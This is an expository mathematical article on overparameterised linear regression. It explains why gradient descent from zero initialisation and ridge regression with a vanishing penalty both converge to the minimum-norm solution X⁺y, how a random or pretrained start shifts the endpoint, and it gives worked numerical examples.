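# When training to convergence gives the minimum-norm solution: gradient descent from zero and ridge regression with a vanishing penalty

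## Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent when weights outnumber examples

Least-squares regression fits a model to data by choosing the weights that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. This choice is usually unique when there are fewer weights than examples, but when there are more, infinitely many choices usually fit the data exactly. Ridge regression restores a unique answer by adding a penalty on large weights. Gradient descent adjusts the weights step by step and needs no penalty to reach a single answer. If every weight starts at zero and training runs to convergence, it reaches the exact fit with the shortest weight vector. Ridge regression approaches the same fit as its penalty shrinks to zero.

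Suppose there are n training examples. Example j consists of an input xⱼ, which is a list of p numbers, and a label yⱼ, the single number that the model should predict. A linear model has p weights, collected in a vector w, and its prediction is xⱼᵀw: multiply each input number by its weight and add up the results. Stacking the inputs as rows gives the data matrix X, with n rows and p columns, and stacking the labels gives the vector y. The product Xw then lists all n predictions at once, and the training loss is

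L(w) = (1/2n) ‖y − Xw‖²

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The factor 1/2n has no effect on which weights are best, but it keeps later formulas tidy.

Linear models are less restrictive than they look, because only the weights have to enter linearly. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give the example of replacing a single number x by the list 1, x, x², …, x^(p − 1). A linear model on that list can represent any polynomial of degree at most p − 1. Five points with different x values determine exactly one polynomial of degree at most four (five weights, five examples), while infinitely many polynomials of degree nine pass through them. The degree-nine model is overparameterised because it has more weights than training examples.

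### The flat set of exact fits

The smallest overparameterised problem has two weights and one example. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses the input (1, 2) with the label 1. The model fits this example exactly when w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, which is a straight line in the plane of weights. The points (1, 0), (0, 1/2), (1/5, 2/5) and (−3, 2) all lie on it. The training loss is zero along the whole line and rises on both sides.

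These four points are interpolating solutions, meaning weights that fit every training example exactly, but they can make different predictions on new inputs. All four predict 2 for the input (2, 4), because it is the single training input doubled. For the input (1, 0), they predict 1, 0, 1/5 and −3, and other interpolating solutions can predict any other value.

If w is an interpolating solution and Xz = 0, then w + z makes the same predictions on the training data, so it interpolates too. Conversely, any two interpolating solutions differ by such a z. These vectors z make up the null space of X, the directions in weight space orthogonal to every training input. The combinations of the training inputs make up the row space. When no input is a combination of the others, which is typical for p > n, an exact fit exists whatever the labels are. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least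 Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) describes the set of interpolators in this case as an affine space (a flat set that need not pass through the origin) of dimension p − n. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, the set has 950,000 dimensions.

Even when p > n, an exact fit may not exist, for example when two examples have the same input but different labels. The weights with the lowest training loss still form a flat set, and what follows applies to that set instead.

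The row space and the null space are orthogonal complements, so every weight vector w is the sum of a unique row-space part r and a unique null-space part z, with ‖w‖² = ‖r‖² + ‖z‖². Interpolating solutions differ only by null-space vectors, so they all share the same r, and the shortest is the one with z = 0. This is the minimum-norm solution, the weight vector with the smallest Euclidean length among all those with the lowest training loss. Petersen and Zech prove that it always exists, is unique, and is the only minimiser of the loss in the row space.

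In the two-weight example, the row space is the line through the origin and (1, 2), and the null space is the line through the origin and (2, −1). The line of solutions runs parallel to the null space and crosses the row space at (1/5, 2/5). That point has length about 0.447, compared with 0.5 for the solution (0, 1/2) and 1 for the solution (1, 0).

Two more objects make it possible to write the minimum-norm solution as a formula. The first is the set of eigenvalues of the p × p matrix XᵀX/n. This matrix has p mutually orthogonal eigenvectors v₁, …, vₚ of length one, and multiplying vᵢ by the matrix simply rescales it by a number sᵢ ≥ 0, its eigenvalue. Concretely, sᵢ is the average over the training examples of (xⱼᵀvᵢ)², so it measures how strongly the inputs extend in the direction vᵢ. It is zero exactly when vᵢ lies in the null space, and with p > n at least p − n of the eigenvalues are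 zero. The eigenvalues also describe the shape of the valley. Writing w* for the minimum-norm solution,

L(w) = L(w*) + ½ Σᵢ sᵢ (vᵢᵀ(w − w*))²

so the loss climbs steeply along directions with a large sᵢ, gently along those with a small one, and not at all where sᵢ = 0.

The second object is the pseudoinverse X⁺, also called the Moore–Penrose inverse. An ordinary inverse of X does not exist when p and n differ, and X⁺ is the nearest substitute: it undoes X on the row space and never produces anything in the null space. The minimum-norm solution is w* = X⁺y, or, spelled out along the eigenvectors,

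X⁺y = Σ (1/sᵢ) vᵢ (vᵢᵀXᵀy/n), summing only over the i with sᵢ > 0.

For the single example (1, 2), the eigenvalues of XᵀX are 5 and 0, and X⁺ is the column (1/5, 2/5). Multiplying X⁺ by the label 1 gives the point (1/5, 2/5) on the line. If p ≤ n and no eigenvalue is zero, the null space of X contains only the zero vector, and X⁺y is the ordinary least-squares solution.

### Ridge regression

The formula for X⁺y divides by every positive eigenvalue, and dividing by a very small one turns a small error in the labels into a large error in the weights. Predictors that nearly duplicate one another are enough to cause this problem, so statisticians met it long before anyone trained models with more weights than examples. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, proposed adding a small positive number to each diagonal entry of XᵀX before inverting it, which biases the estimates but can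 lower their mean squared error.

The same estimate comes from a penalised version of the loss. Ridge regression minimises

L(w) + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the gradient to zero gives (XᵀX + nλI)w = Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix, and hence the closed form

w(λ) = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

The matrix XᵀX/n + λI is invertible however many weights there are, because its eigenvalues, sᵢ + λ, cannot be zero when λ is positive. So ridge regression has exactly one solution for each positive λ, even when plain least squares has infinitely many.

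For the two-weight example the formula reduces to w(λ) = (1, 2)/(5 + λ). With λ = 5 the weights are (0.1, 0.2) and the model predicts 0.5 for an example whose label is 1, so it underfits badly. With λ = 0.05 the weights are about (0.198, 0.396) and the prediction is 0.99. At λ = 0 the general formula cannot be used, because XᵀX has a zero eigenvalue and therefore no inverse. The limit as λ falls to zero through positive values still exists and equals X⁺y. Hastie and colleagues call the minimum-norm solution "ridgeless" least squares for this reason, and *Comparing regularisation paths of (conjugate) gradient estimators in ridge regression* (2025) defines the ridge estimator at λ = 0 as X⁺y.

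The scaling of the ridge penalty varies across the literature. Petersen and Zech minimise ‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖², without a 1/n factor on the squared error, so their λ corresponds to nλ here.

### Gradient descent and gradient flow

Gradient descent never inverts a matrix. It starts from some weights, computes the slope of the loss there, takes a small step downhill and repeats. For the squared loss, a step of size ε from the current weights wₖ gives

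wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + (ε/n) Xᵀ(y − Xwₖ).

The vector y − Xwₖ contains the model's current error on each example. Multiplying it by Xᵀ adds up the training inputs, each weighted by its error, so examples the model already fits exactly contribute nothing to the step.

Landweber (1951) introduced this update in *An iteration formula for Fredholm integral equations of the first kind* to solve ill-posed equations, whose solution is not unique or changes greatly with small errors in the data. The paper applied it to fluid flow around elongated bodies.

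In the two-weight example, with both weights starting at zero and ε = 0.1, gradient descent moves the weights to (0.1, 0.2), then (0.15, 0.3), then (0.175, 0.35). The predictions are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the error halves at each step. The weights stay in the row space and approach (1/5, 2/5).

The mathematics is often cleaner when the steps become infinitely small. Gradient descent then turns into gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously with a time t according to the differential equation

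dw/dt = (1/n) Xᵀ(y − Xw), with w(0) = 0.

Taking k steps of size ε corresponds roughly to running the flow for a time t = kε. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) point out in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that, conversely, gradient descent is the forward Euler method applied to the flow. Forward Euler is one of the most basic ways to approximate the solution of a differential equation. In the example the flow is w(t) = (1 − e⁻⁵ᵗ)(1/5, 2/5), where the 5 in the exponent is the one positive eigenvalue.

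### The question of which solution training reaches

Gradient descent and gradient flow have no penalty λ. The loss contains only the training errors, so all interpolating solutions have the same loss, and the gradient is zero at each of them. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) observes that the curvature of the loss cannot distinguish them either, because for a linear model with squared loss it is the matrix XᵀX/n everywhere. Zhao asks, "Among all zero-error solutions, which one does gradient descent find?" The answer must depend on the procedure, including the starting point, the form of the steps, and the way the weights enter the model. Researchers call a preference that arises without a penalty in the loss implicit bias or implicit regularisation. Such a preference does not guarantee that the preferred solution predicts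 well.

Gradient descent from zero can be expected to give weights similar to a ridge solution, because the ridge penalty grows with squared distance from the origin, and gradient descent starts at the origin and moves away only in response to training errors. Early in training the weights are small and the model underfits, much as it does under a heavy penalty. Later the fit tightens, as it would under a lighter one. In the two-weight example, the first step of gradient descent lands on (0.1, 0.2), the ridge solution for λ = 5, and every later step lands on the ridge solution for some smaller λ. This exact match is special to problems with one positive eigenvalue. In general the two paths stay close but share only their endpoints, zero weights and X⁺y. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) lists the shared endpoint at X⁺y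 as a "folklore" result.

The question attracted far more attention after 2016, when Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image-recognition networks could fit labels assigned at random. A network that can memorise noise can also fit the correct training labels in ways that fail on new images, so a low training loss does not guarantee good predictions. Yet the same kinds of network predicted well after training on the correct labels, and did so only somewhat less accurately when the researchers switched off weight decay and the other explicit regularisers. Model capacity and penalties in the loss could not fully explain this, so researchers suspected that the training algorithm played a part. Zhang and colleagues then analysed linear models, a simpler case, and showed that stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent using one example, or a few, at each step) selects the minimum-norm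 solution if it starts at zero and ends up fitting every label.

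## Showing that training from zero and a shrinking penalty end at the same weights

Zhang and colleagues prove their result for linear models with a short geometric argument, which also works for gradient descent on all the data at once. The argument finds where training ends without solving any equation. A longer calculation gives the weights at every moment of training and at every ridge penalty, so it also shows how quickly training and ridge regression approach their shared endpoint.

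### Why the weights stay in the row space

Each gradient descent step is a sum of the training inputs weighted by their current errors, so it lies in the row space whatever the errors are. Zero also lies in the row space, and adding two vectors in the row space gives another one. Weights that start at zero therefore remain there after one step and after a million. After k steps,

wₖ = Xᵀaₖ, where aₖ = (ε/n) [(y − Xw₀) + (y − Xw₁) + … + (y − Xwₖ₋₁)].

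The vector aₖ holds a running total of the errors for each of the n examples. Under gradient flow, the sum becomes an integral over time, and the conclusion is the same. If the weights converge, their limit also lies in the row space, because a finite-dimensional subspace contains the limits of its convergent sequences.

The row space contains exactly one least-squares solution. It contains at least one because the row-space part r of any least-squares solution makes the same predictions on the training data as that solution.

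Suppose the row space held another least-squares solution, r′. The predictions Xr and Xr′ are equally far from y, so if they differed, their midpoint would be closer to y than either. The average of r and r′ predicts that midpoint, so it would fit better than a least-squares solution, which is impossible. So X(r − r′) = 0, which puts r − r′ in the null space. But r − r′ is also in the row space, and the only vector in both spaces is zero, so r′ = r.

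This single solution is the minimum-norm solution X⁺y, so if training from zero converges to a least-squares solution, it must converge to this one. Hastie and colleagues give essentially this proof.

The "if" still needs an argument. Zhao states the result conditionally, because the book goes on to nonlinear models, where reaching zero error and selecting among zero-error solutions are separate problems. For least squares, convergence is easy to prove. Write w* for X⁺y. The gradient of the loss is zero at w*, so Xᵀy = XᵀXw*, and the gradient flow equation turns into an equation for the gap between the current weights and w*:

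d(w − w*)/dt = −(XᵀX/n)(w − w*).

The gap lies in the row space, where XᵀX/n has only positive eigenvalues. Each component of the gap therefore decays exponentially, and the slowest decays at the rate of the smallest positive eigenvalue, sₘᵢₙ. This gives

‖w(t) − w*‖ ≤ exp(−sₘᵢₙt) ‖w*‖.

Gradient descent behaves the same way, except that each step multiplies the component of the gap along vᵢ by 1 − εsᵢ. In the row space, these factors lie strictly between −1 and 1 when the steps are small enough. In *Over-parametrization helps gradient descent find a global minimum*, Marc Lelarge shows that if no eigenvalue is negative, the excess training loss after k steps is at most ‖w₀ − w*‖²/(8kε), a bound that shrinks only as 1/k. Lelarge also shows that this loss falls exponentially when no training input is a linear combination of the others.

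*Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives another proof, which does not refer to the row space. It first shows that gradient descent with steps no larger than 1/sₘₐₓ, where sₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue, never moves further away from any least-squares solution. Suppose training from zero ended at a solution q that was not the shortest solution w*. The line from q through w* lies inside the set of solutions, so for any c > 0 it contains a solution β beyond w*, at distance c‖w*‖ from w*.

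- The distance from β to q is ‖q − w*‖ + c‖w*‖, because the three points lie on one line.
- The distance from β to the origin is √(1 + c²) ‖w*‖, by Pythagoras, because w* is perpendicular to the flat set.

Training began at the origin and cannot have moved away from β, so q is no farther from β than the origin is. Rearranging gives ‖q − w*‖ ≤ (√(1 + c²) − c) ‖w*‖. The bracket is about 0.05 when c = 10 and about 0.0005 when c = 1,000. Since c can be arbitrarily large, q and w* are equal. The argument requires only that the loss is smooth and convex and that its minimisers form a flat set, so it also covers some losses other than squared error.

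### The same geometry for ridge regression

Setting the gradient of the ridge objective to zero and solving for the w in the penalty term gives

w(λ) = Xᵀ(y − Xw(λ)) / (nλ).

So the ridge solution is also a combination of the training inputs, with coefficients proportional to the errors that remain at the solution. Gradient descent gets its coefficients by adding up errors during training, while ridge regression divides its small remaining errors by a small λ.

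To find the limit, compare w(λ) with w*. Because w(λ) minimises the penalised loss,

L(w(λ)) + (λ/2)‖w(λ)‖² ≤ L(w*) + (λ/2)‖w*‖².

Since w* minimizes the training loss, the inequality can hold only if ‖w(λ)‖ ≤ ‖w*‖. The inequality also implies that the training loss of w(λ) exceeds the minimum by at most (λ/2)‖w*‖². So as λ falls to zero, the ridge weights stay within a bounded part of the row space while their loss approaches the minimum. Since w* is the only point in the row space with minimal loss, w(λ) converges to it.

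### Solving for the whole path

The eigenvectors of XᵀX/n split the problem into p separate problems with one unknown each. Let cᵢ = vᵢᵀw be the coordinate of the weights along vᵢ, and let bᵢ = vᵢᵀXᵀy/n, a fixed number that depends only on the data. Multiplying the gradient flow equation by vᵢᵀ gives

dcᵢ/dt = bᵢ − sᵢcᵢ, with cᵢ(0) = 0.

If sᵢ is positive, the solution is cᵢ(t) = (1 − exp(−sᵢt)) bᵢ/sᵢ. The coordinate rises from zero and levels off at bᵢ/sᵢ. If sᵢ is zero, then Xvᵢ = 0 and so bᵢ = 0 as well. Nothing pushes the coordinate in either direction, and it stays at zero for all time. Putting the coordinates back together gives the exact solution, which Ali and colleagues state as a lemma:

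w(t) = (XᵀX)⁺ (I − exp(−tXᵀX/n)) Xᵀy.

Here exp(A) is the matrix exponential I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …, and for symmetric A it keeps the eigenvectors and replaces each eigenvalue with its exponential. Differentiating the formula confirms that it satisfies the flow equation.

*A functional central limit theorem for kernel gradient flow* (2026) writes the same solution without a pseudoinverse, as an integral. In the present notation it is

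w(t) = ∫₀ᵗ exp(−uXᵀX/n) du · Xᵀy/n.

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s > 0, the integral equals (1 − exp(−ts))/s. Along a null direction, it equals t, which grows without limit, but this doesn't affect the weights because Xᵀy has no component in that direction.

Ridge regression separates in the same way. Its defining equation becomes (sᵢ + λ)cᵢ = bᵢ, and every method then differs from the minimum-norm solution only by a factor in each coordinate:

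| Method | Coordinate along vᵢ when sᵢ > 0 | Coordinate along vᵢ when sᵢ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow for time t | (1 − exp(−tsᵢ)) · bᵢ/sᵢ | 0 |
| Gradient descent, k steps of size ε | (1 − (1 − εsᵢ)ᵏ) · bᵢ/sᵢ | 0 |
| Ridge regression with penalty λ | sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ) · bᵢ/sᵢ | 0 |
| Minimum-norm solution X⁺y | bᵢ/sᵢ | 0 |

A factor like this, which depends on the data only through the eigenvalue, is called a spectral filter. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) gives a single formula for the test error of models with a fixed kernel, into which different filters can be inserted. Inserting the filter for gradient flow, for ridge regression, or for a method that keeps only some directions gives that method's test error.

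For any fixed s > 0, the table's gradient-flow filter 1 − exp(−ts) tends to 1 as t grows, and its ridge filter s/(s + λ) tends to 1 as λ falls to zero. In the null directions, both methods' coordinates are zero for every t and λ. So both methods converge to coordinates bᵢ/sᵢ in the row space and zero elsewhere, which are the coordinates of X⁺y.

The gradient-flow filter differs from 1 by exp(−ts), which shrinks exponentially in t, while the ridge filter differs from 1 by λ/(s + λ), which is roughly proportional to λ when λ is small. Both filters converge most slowly at the smallest positive eigenvalue, sₘᵢₙ, so the distance from w(λ) to w* is at most λ/(sₘᵢₙ + λ) times ‖w*‖. Petersen and Zech prove a bound of the same order in λ.

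The filter for an eigenvalue s reaches 0.99 at about t = 4.6/s for gradient flow and λ = s/99 for ridge. With s = 2, t ≈ 2.3 and λ ≈ 0.02, while with s = 0.002, t ≈ 2,300 and λ ≈ 0.00002. So when the data have very small positive eigenvalues, both methods can end up far from X⁺y in practice, although they have the same limit.

The result for gradient flow does not automatically carry over to gradient descent. Ali and colleagues use a bound from numerical analysis on the distance between the two after K steps, but the bound contains the factor exp(Kεsₘₐₓ) − 1, so it becomes useless as K grows. The limit for gradient descent follows instead from the table, because (1 − εsᵢ)ᵏ tends to zero as k grows whenever 0 < εsᵢ < 2.

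### One input and two weights

With a single training example that has input (1, 1) and label 2, the model fits exactly when w₁ + w₂ = 2. The weights (2, 0) and (0, 2), both of length 2, therefore have zero loss, as do (3, −1), of length about 3.16, and (1, 1), of length about 1.41. The row space is the line through the origin and (1, 1), where XᵀX has eigenvalue 2. The null space is the line through the origin and (1, −1), where XᵀX has eigenvalue 0.

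Gradient flow gives the two weights the same equation:

dw₁/dt = 2 − w₁ − w₂ and dw₂/dt = 2 − w₁ − w₂.

The weights start equal and change at equal rates, so they stay equal, which is the row-space argument in its simplest form. Writing a for their common value leaves da/dt = 2 − 2a, and hence

w(t) = (1 − exp(−2t)) (1, 1).

Each weight is about 0.632 at t = 0.5, 0.865 at t = 1, and 0.982 at t = 2. For ridge regression, XᵀX multiplies (1, 1) by 2 and Xᵀy is (2, 2), so

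w(λ) = 2/(2 + λ) · (1, 1).

With ridge regression, each weight is 0.5 for λ = 2, about 0.952 for λ = 0.1, and about 0.995 for λ = 0.01. As λ shrinks to zero, the weights approach (1, 1), the exact fit with the smallest norm. Gradient descent from zero converges to the same point along the same line.

Gradient descent with ε = 0.1 gives each weight the value 1 − 0.8ᵏ after k steps, so ten steps reach about 0.893, slightly ahead of gradient flow at t = 1. The numerical-analysis bound can be very loose at long times. After 100 steps, the bound on the difference between the two paths is about 69 million, while the actual difference is about three billionths.

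### When no weights fit the labels exactly

Both proofs hold even when the loss cannot reach zero. Suppose the training set contains the input (1, 1) twice, once with the label 1 and once with the label 3. No weights can predict both labels, and the best prediction is their average, 2. XᵀX/n and Xᵀy/n are the same as in the one-example problem, so the two paths are unchanged and still end at (1, 1), where the training loss is 0.5.

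In general, we can write the labels as y = ŷ + u, where ŷ is the closest vector to y that the model can produce. The remainder u is orthogonal to everything the model can predict, so Xᵀu = 0 and Xᵀy = Xᵀŷ. The gradient flow and ridge equations depend on the labels only through Xᵀy, so both methods give the same weights as they would if the labels were ŷ. Some weights fit ŷ exactly, so both limits are X⁺ŷ, which equals X⁺y.

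In this case the weights converge, but the running totals of the errors do not. In the example, the errors settle at −1 and +1, so the total for the first copy falls without limit while the total for the second rises. At t = 100 the totals are about −49.5 and 50.5. Because the two inputs are identical, the weights depend only on the sum of the totals, which has settled at 1.

### When examples outnumber weights

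When a model has fewer weights than examples, there is usually only one least-squares solution. For a model with one weight, inputs 1 and 2, and labels 1 and 3, that solution is w = 7/5. Gradient descent reaches it from any starting point, and ridge regression approaches it as λ shrinks to zero. The equivalence still holds, but it doesn't show which solution either method would select if there were several.

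A large number of examples does not guarantee a unique solution. Suppose a model has three inputs: a temperature in Celsius, the same temperature in Fahrenheit, and the constant 1. The Fahrenheit value always equals 1.8 times the Celsius value plus 32, so adding any multiple of (−1.8, 1, −32) to the weights changes no prediction, even with a million examples. Training from zero and ridge regression with a vanishing penalty again pick the shortest of infinitely many solutions. The solution is unique only when the null space contains nothing besides zero. Having more weights than examples guarantees that the null space contains nonzero vectors, but redundant inputs can also produce them in smaller models.

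### Predictions that never mention the weights

The endpoint is a combination of training inputs, so it can be described with n numbers instead of p. Let K = XXᵀ, the n × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product xᵢᵀxⱼ. If no training input is a linear combination of the others, then K is invertible, X⁺ = XᵀK⁻¹, and w* = XᵀK⁻¹y. The running totals of the errors converge to the coefficients K⁻¹y.

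For a new input x, let K(x, X) be the row of its inner products with the training inputs, xᵀx₁, …, xᵀxₙ. The prediction of the minimum-norm solution is

xᵀw* = K(x, X) K⁻¹ y.

The weights have dropped out entirely. Ridge regression has a matching form, because the matrix identity (XᵀX + nλI)Xᵀ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI) lets one move Xᵀ past the inverse:

xᵀw(λ) = K(x, X) (K + nλI)⁻¹ y.

Gradient flow from zero gives

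xᵀw(t) = K(x, X) (I − exp(−tK/n)) K⁻¹ y.

Ablin's *Exercises* includes the derivation of both formulas as a problem, but uses a loss without the factor 1/n, so t and λ appear there without the n. As t grows, the exponential goes to zero, and as λ falls to zero, K + nλI becomes K, so both formulas become K(x, X)K⁻¹y. If some training inputs are combinations of others, as with the duplicated input above, K has no inverse and its pseudoinverse replaces K⁻¹.

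In the example with input (1, 1) and label 2, K is the single number 2 and K(x, X) is x₁ + x₂. The minimum-norm prediction is (x₁ + x₂) · ½ · 2 = x₁ + x₂, which matches the prediction from the weights (1, 1).

The kernel form takes less computation when weights far outnumber examples. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) states that computing a ridge solution takes on the order of np · min(n, p) operations. When p > n, achieving this requires solving the n × n problem. With 1,000 examples and a million weights, the matrix to invert has a million entries instead of a trillion.

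Petersen and Zech extend their results to infinitely many weights by replacing each input with an infinite list of features. Ridge regression still tends to the minimum-norm solution as the penalty shrinks to zero, because the training data span at most n dimensions.

For instance, take a single number x between −1 and 1 and use all its powers 1, x, x², … as features, so the model has infinitely many weights. The inner product of the feature lists of x and z is 1 + xz + (xz)² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − xz). With a single training example at 0.5 with label 1, K is 4/3 and the formula gives the prediction 0.75/(1 − 0.5x), which equals 1 at the training point and 0.75 at x = 0.

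### The conditions the proofs used

Neither proof needed more weights than examples, labels that the model can fit, or any assumption about how the data arose. On the ridge side, the starting point and the step size play no part, because there is exactly one solution for each positive λ. What ridge regression needs is a penalty on squared Euclidean distance from zero, and a λ that falls all the way to zero. The training side needs five conditions:

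1. The loss is squared error. This makes the flow equation linear in the weights, and the exact solution depends on that linearity.
2. The model is linear in its weights. The training inputs then span the same row space at every step. In a model whose gradients change during training, there is no fixed space for the weights to stay in.
3. The weights start in the row space, and zero is the usual choice. No gradient step changes the null-space part of the weights, so any such part present at the start is still there at the end.
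4. The steps are plain gradient steps and are small enough to be stable. For a constant step size, this means that εsᵢ is less than 2 for every eigenvalue. An optimiser that rescales each coordinate separately can take the weights out of the row space.
5. Training continues without limit. At any finite time the gradient-flow filter is below 1 in every direction, and it is furthest below 1 where the positive eigenvalues are smallest.

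## Checking where training starts

The condition that training starts in the row space is easy to break without noticing, because training code usually draws the starting weights at random. A random vector with a million entries will not lie in the subspace that 50,000 training inputs span. Training from such a start still reaches the lowest training loss, but ends at a solution other than X⁺y.

### The solution nearest the start

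Gradient steps never change z₀, the null-space part of the starting weights w₀. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes z₀ as the part of w₀ that the data do not "see".

A change of variable shows where training ends. Write u = w − w₀ for the displacement from the start. The training errors are then

y − Xw = (y − Xw₀) − Xu

so training w on the labels y is the same problem as training u from zero on the labels y − Xw₀, which are the errors of the starting weights. The earlier proof applies to u as it stands. The displacement converges to X⁺(y − Xw₀), the shortest one that minimises the loss, and the weights converge to

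w₀ + X⁺(y − Xw₀) = X⁺y + z₀.

This is the least-squares solution nearest the starting point. Petersen and Zech state the right-hand form, and *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) adds that gradient descent takes a nearly direct route to that solution.

The same substitution works for ridge regression. Minimising L(w) + (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖² is ordinary ridge regression in u, so as λ falls to zero its solution tends to the point that gradient descent reaches from w₀. The equivalence therefore holds for any start if the penalty measures distance from that start. It fails if the start is outside the row space and the penalty is the usual one on distance from zero.

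If training on the same single example, with input (1, 1) and label 2, starts at (−1, 1), the initial prediction is 0 and the error is 2. Since X⁺ is the column (1/2, 1/2), the weights move by 2 · (1/2, 1/2) = (1, 1) and end at (0, 2), not at the minimum-norm solution (1, 1). Gradient flow follows w(t) = (−1, 1) + (1 − exp(−2t))(1, 1), and the ridge path with the shifted penalty is (−1, 1) + 2/(2 + λ) · (1, 1). The endpoint (0, 2) is closer to the start than (1, 1) is, at a distance of about 1.41 compared with 2.

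Both solutions fit the example, but for the new input (1, 0) one predicts 0 and the other predicts 1. But the starting point doesn't affect predictions for inputs in the row space. A nonzero start also doesn't always change the solution. For example, training from (3, 3) ends at (1, 1) because (3, 3) has no null-space part.

*Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) points out that varying the starting weights can produce every interpolating solution. Plain gradient descent is therefore biased towards weights near its starting point rather than small weights in general.

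The result also holds for stochastic gradient descent with one example per step, if some weights fit every label. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) proves it for step sizes ε no larger than 1/‖xⱼ‖² for any example. Let eᵢ be the error at step i on the example used there, whose input is x₍ᵢ₎. Every interpolating solution q then satisfies

‖q − w₀‖² = ‖q − wₖ‖² + ε Σ (2 − ε‖x₍ᵢ₎‖²) eᵢ², summing over the first k steps.

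The sum does not involve q, so in the limit the squared distances from q to the start and from q to the endpoint differ by the same amount for every q. The same q therefore minimises both distances. The distance to the endpoint is smallest when q is the endpoint, so the endpoint is the solution nearest the start.

### What a random start costs

Suppose a linear model has p = 1,000 weights and n = 100 training examples, and each starting weight is drawn independently with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The null space of X has 900 dimensions, and the starting weights have variance 0.01 along each of them, so ‖z₀‖², the squared norm of their null-space component, averages 900 × 0.01 = 9. If the draws are normal, the standard deviation of ‖z₀‖² is about 0.4, so almost every seed gives a value close to 9. Since z₀ is perpendicular to X⁺y, the squared norm of the final weights averages ‖X⁺y‖²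 + 9.

Suppose the labels come from true weights θ plus noise, and the entries of a new input are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected squared gap between the predictions of w and θ is then ‖w − θ‖². Adding z₀ to the minimum-norm solution raises this expectation by 9 on average, because the cross term averages to zero when the starting weights are independent of the data.

That is large compared with the signal. If θ has length 1, the labels are noiseless and the training inputs are Gaussian, the expected squared error is 1 for a model that always predicts zero, 0.9 for the minimum-norm solution and 9.9 for the solution from the random start. Both solutions fit all 100 training examples exactly.

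A lemma by Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*, covers noisy labels too. For Gaussian inputs, with n and p growing at a fixed ratio γ = n/p < 1 and label noise of variance σ², the expected error approaches

(1 − γ)‖θ‖² + E‖w − X⁺y‖² + σ²γ/(1 − γ).

The middle term is the error added by a random displacement in the null space. The same paper reports that when neural networks were trained on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10 from initial weights of different scales, test loss grew roughly as the cube of the weight norm. The linear calculation gives a square, so it does not explain the cube.

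In the linear model, starting from random weights with standard deviation τ adds τ²(p − n) on average to the squared norm of the solution. With 1,000 weights and τ = 0.1, this excess falls from 9 to 5 as the training set grows from 100 to 500 examples, and reaches zero at 1,000. Adding weights does not remove it, even with the common choice τ = 1/√p, because the excess is then 1 − n/p, which approaches 1 as p grows.

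Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the null space the "frozen subspace". They also study well-timed early stopping, using ridge regression as a close approximation. When the signal is much stronger than the noise, the test error grows linearly with the variance of the starting weights if there are fewer examples than weights, grows as the square root of that variance if the numbers are equal, and does not depend on it if there are more examples than weights. The starting weights matter in the equal case, even though no direction is frozen, because some eigenvalues are tiny and training has to stop before the starting weights have decayed along those directions.

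The figure of 9 depends on the identity covariance, and it would be smaller if new inputs barely extended in the directions that the training inputs miss. In the earlier example with both Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures, every valid new input obeys the same relation as the training inputs, so the leftover part changes no prediction unless one of the two sensors fails.

### Detecting and removing the leftover part

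The direct check is to compute w − X⁺Xw, the projection of the final weights w on the null space. If no training input is a linear combination of the others, this equals w − Xᵀa, where a is the solution of the n × n system XXᵀa = Xw. A result of zero means that the weights lie in the row space. If the result equals z₀, the null-space component came from the starting weights. Any other result means that something else changed this component, such as an optimiser that rescales each coordinate.

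A second check, which needs no linear algebra, is to train the model twice from different random seeds and compare the predictions on new, unlabeled inputs. Both runs fit the training data at convergence, so their predictions can differ only because of their leftover parts. In the example, the mean squared difference is about 18, twice the test error that one random start adds. Half the mean squared difference estimates this added error for any input covariance, as long as the starts are independent with mean zero.

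Two runs from the same pretrained checkpoint agree perfectly whatever the checkpoint's null-space component is, so comparing them can't detect that component. If runs from different starting points stop early, they also disagree along row-space directions with small eigenvalues, so the comparison overstates the permanent effect of the starting point.

For a linear model, the simplest remedy is to start at zero. A random start also works if it is small enough: keeping the added error below 0.01 in the example requires a standard deviation below about 0.0033. One can also subtract the null-space part of the weights after training, which doesn't change the training predictions. *Minnorm training* (2018) used a linear model with this part removed as a benchmark. The training algorithm it proposes eventually matched the benchmark and gave the same test error whatever the scale of the starting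 weights, while ordinary gradient descent did not.

Averaging the final weights of several runs also helps. With ten independent starts, the expected error due to initialization falls from 9 to 0.9. Weight decay shrinks what remains of the initial weights, and stronger decay shrinks it faster.

### Pretrained weights as the start

Fine-tuning starts from the weights of a model already trained on other data, and the goal may be to keep z₀. Fine-tuning a linear model to convergence gives the solution for the new data nearest the pretrained weights, so the weights keep their old values in every direction orthogonal to all the new inputs.

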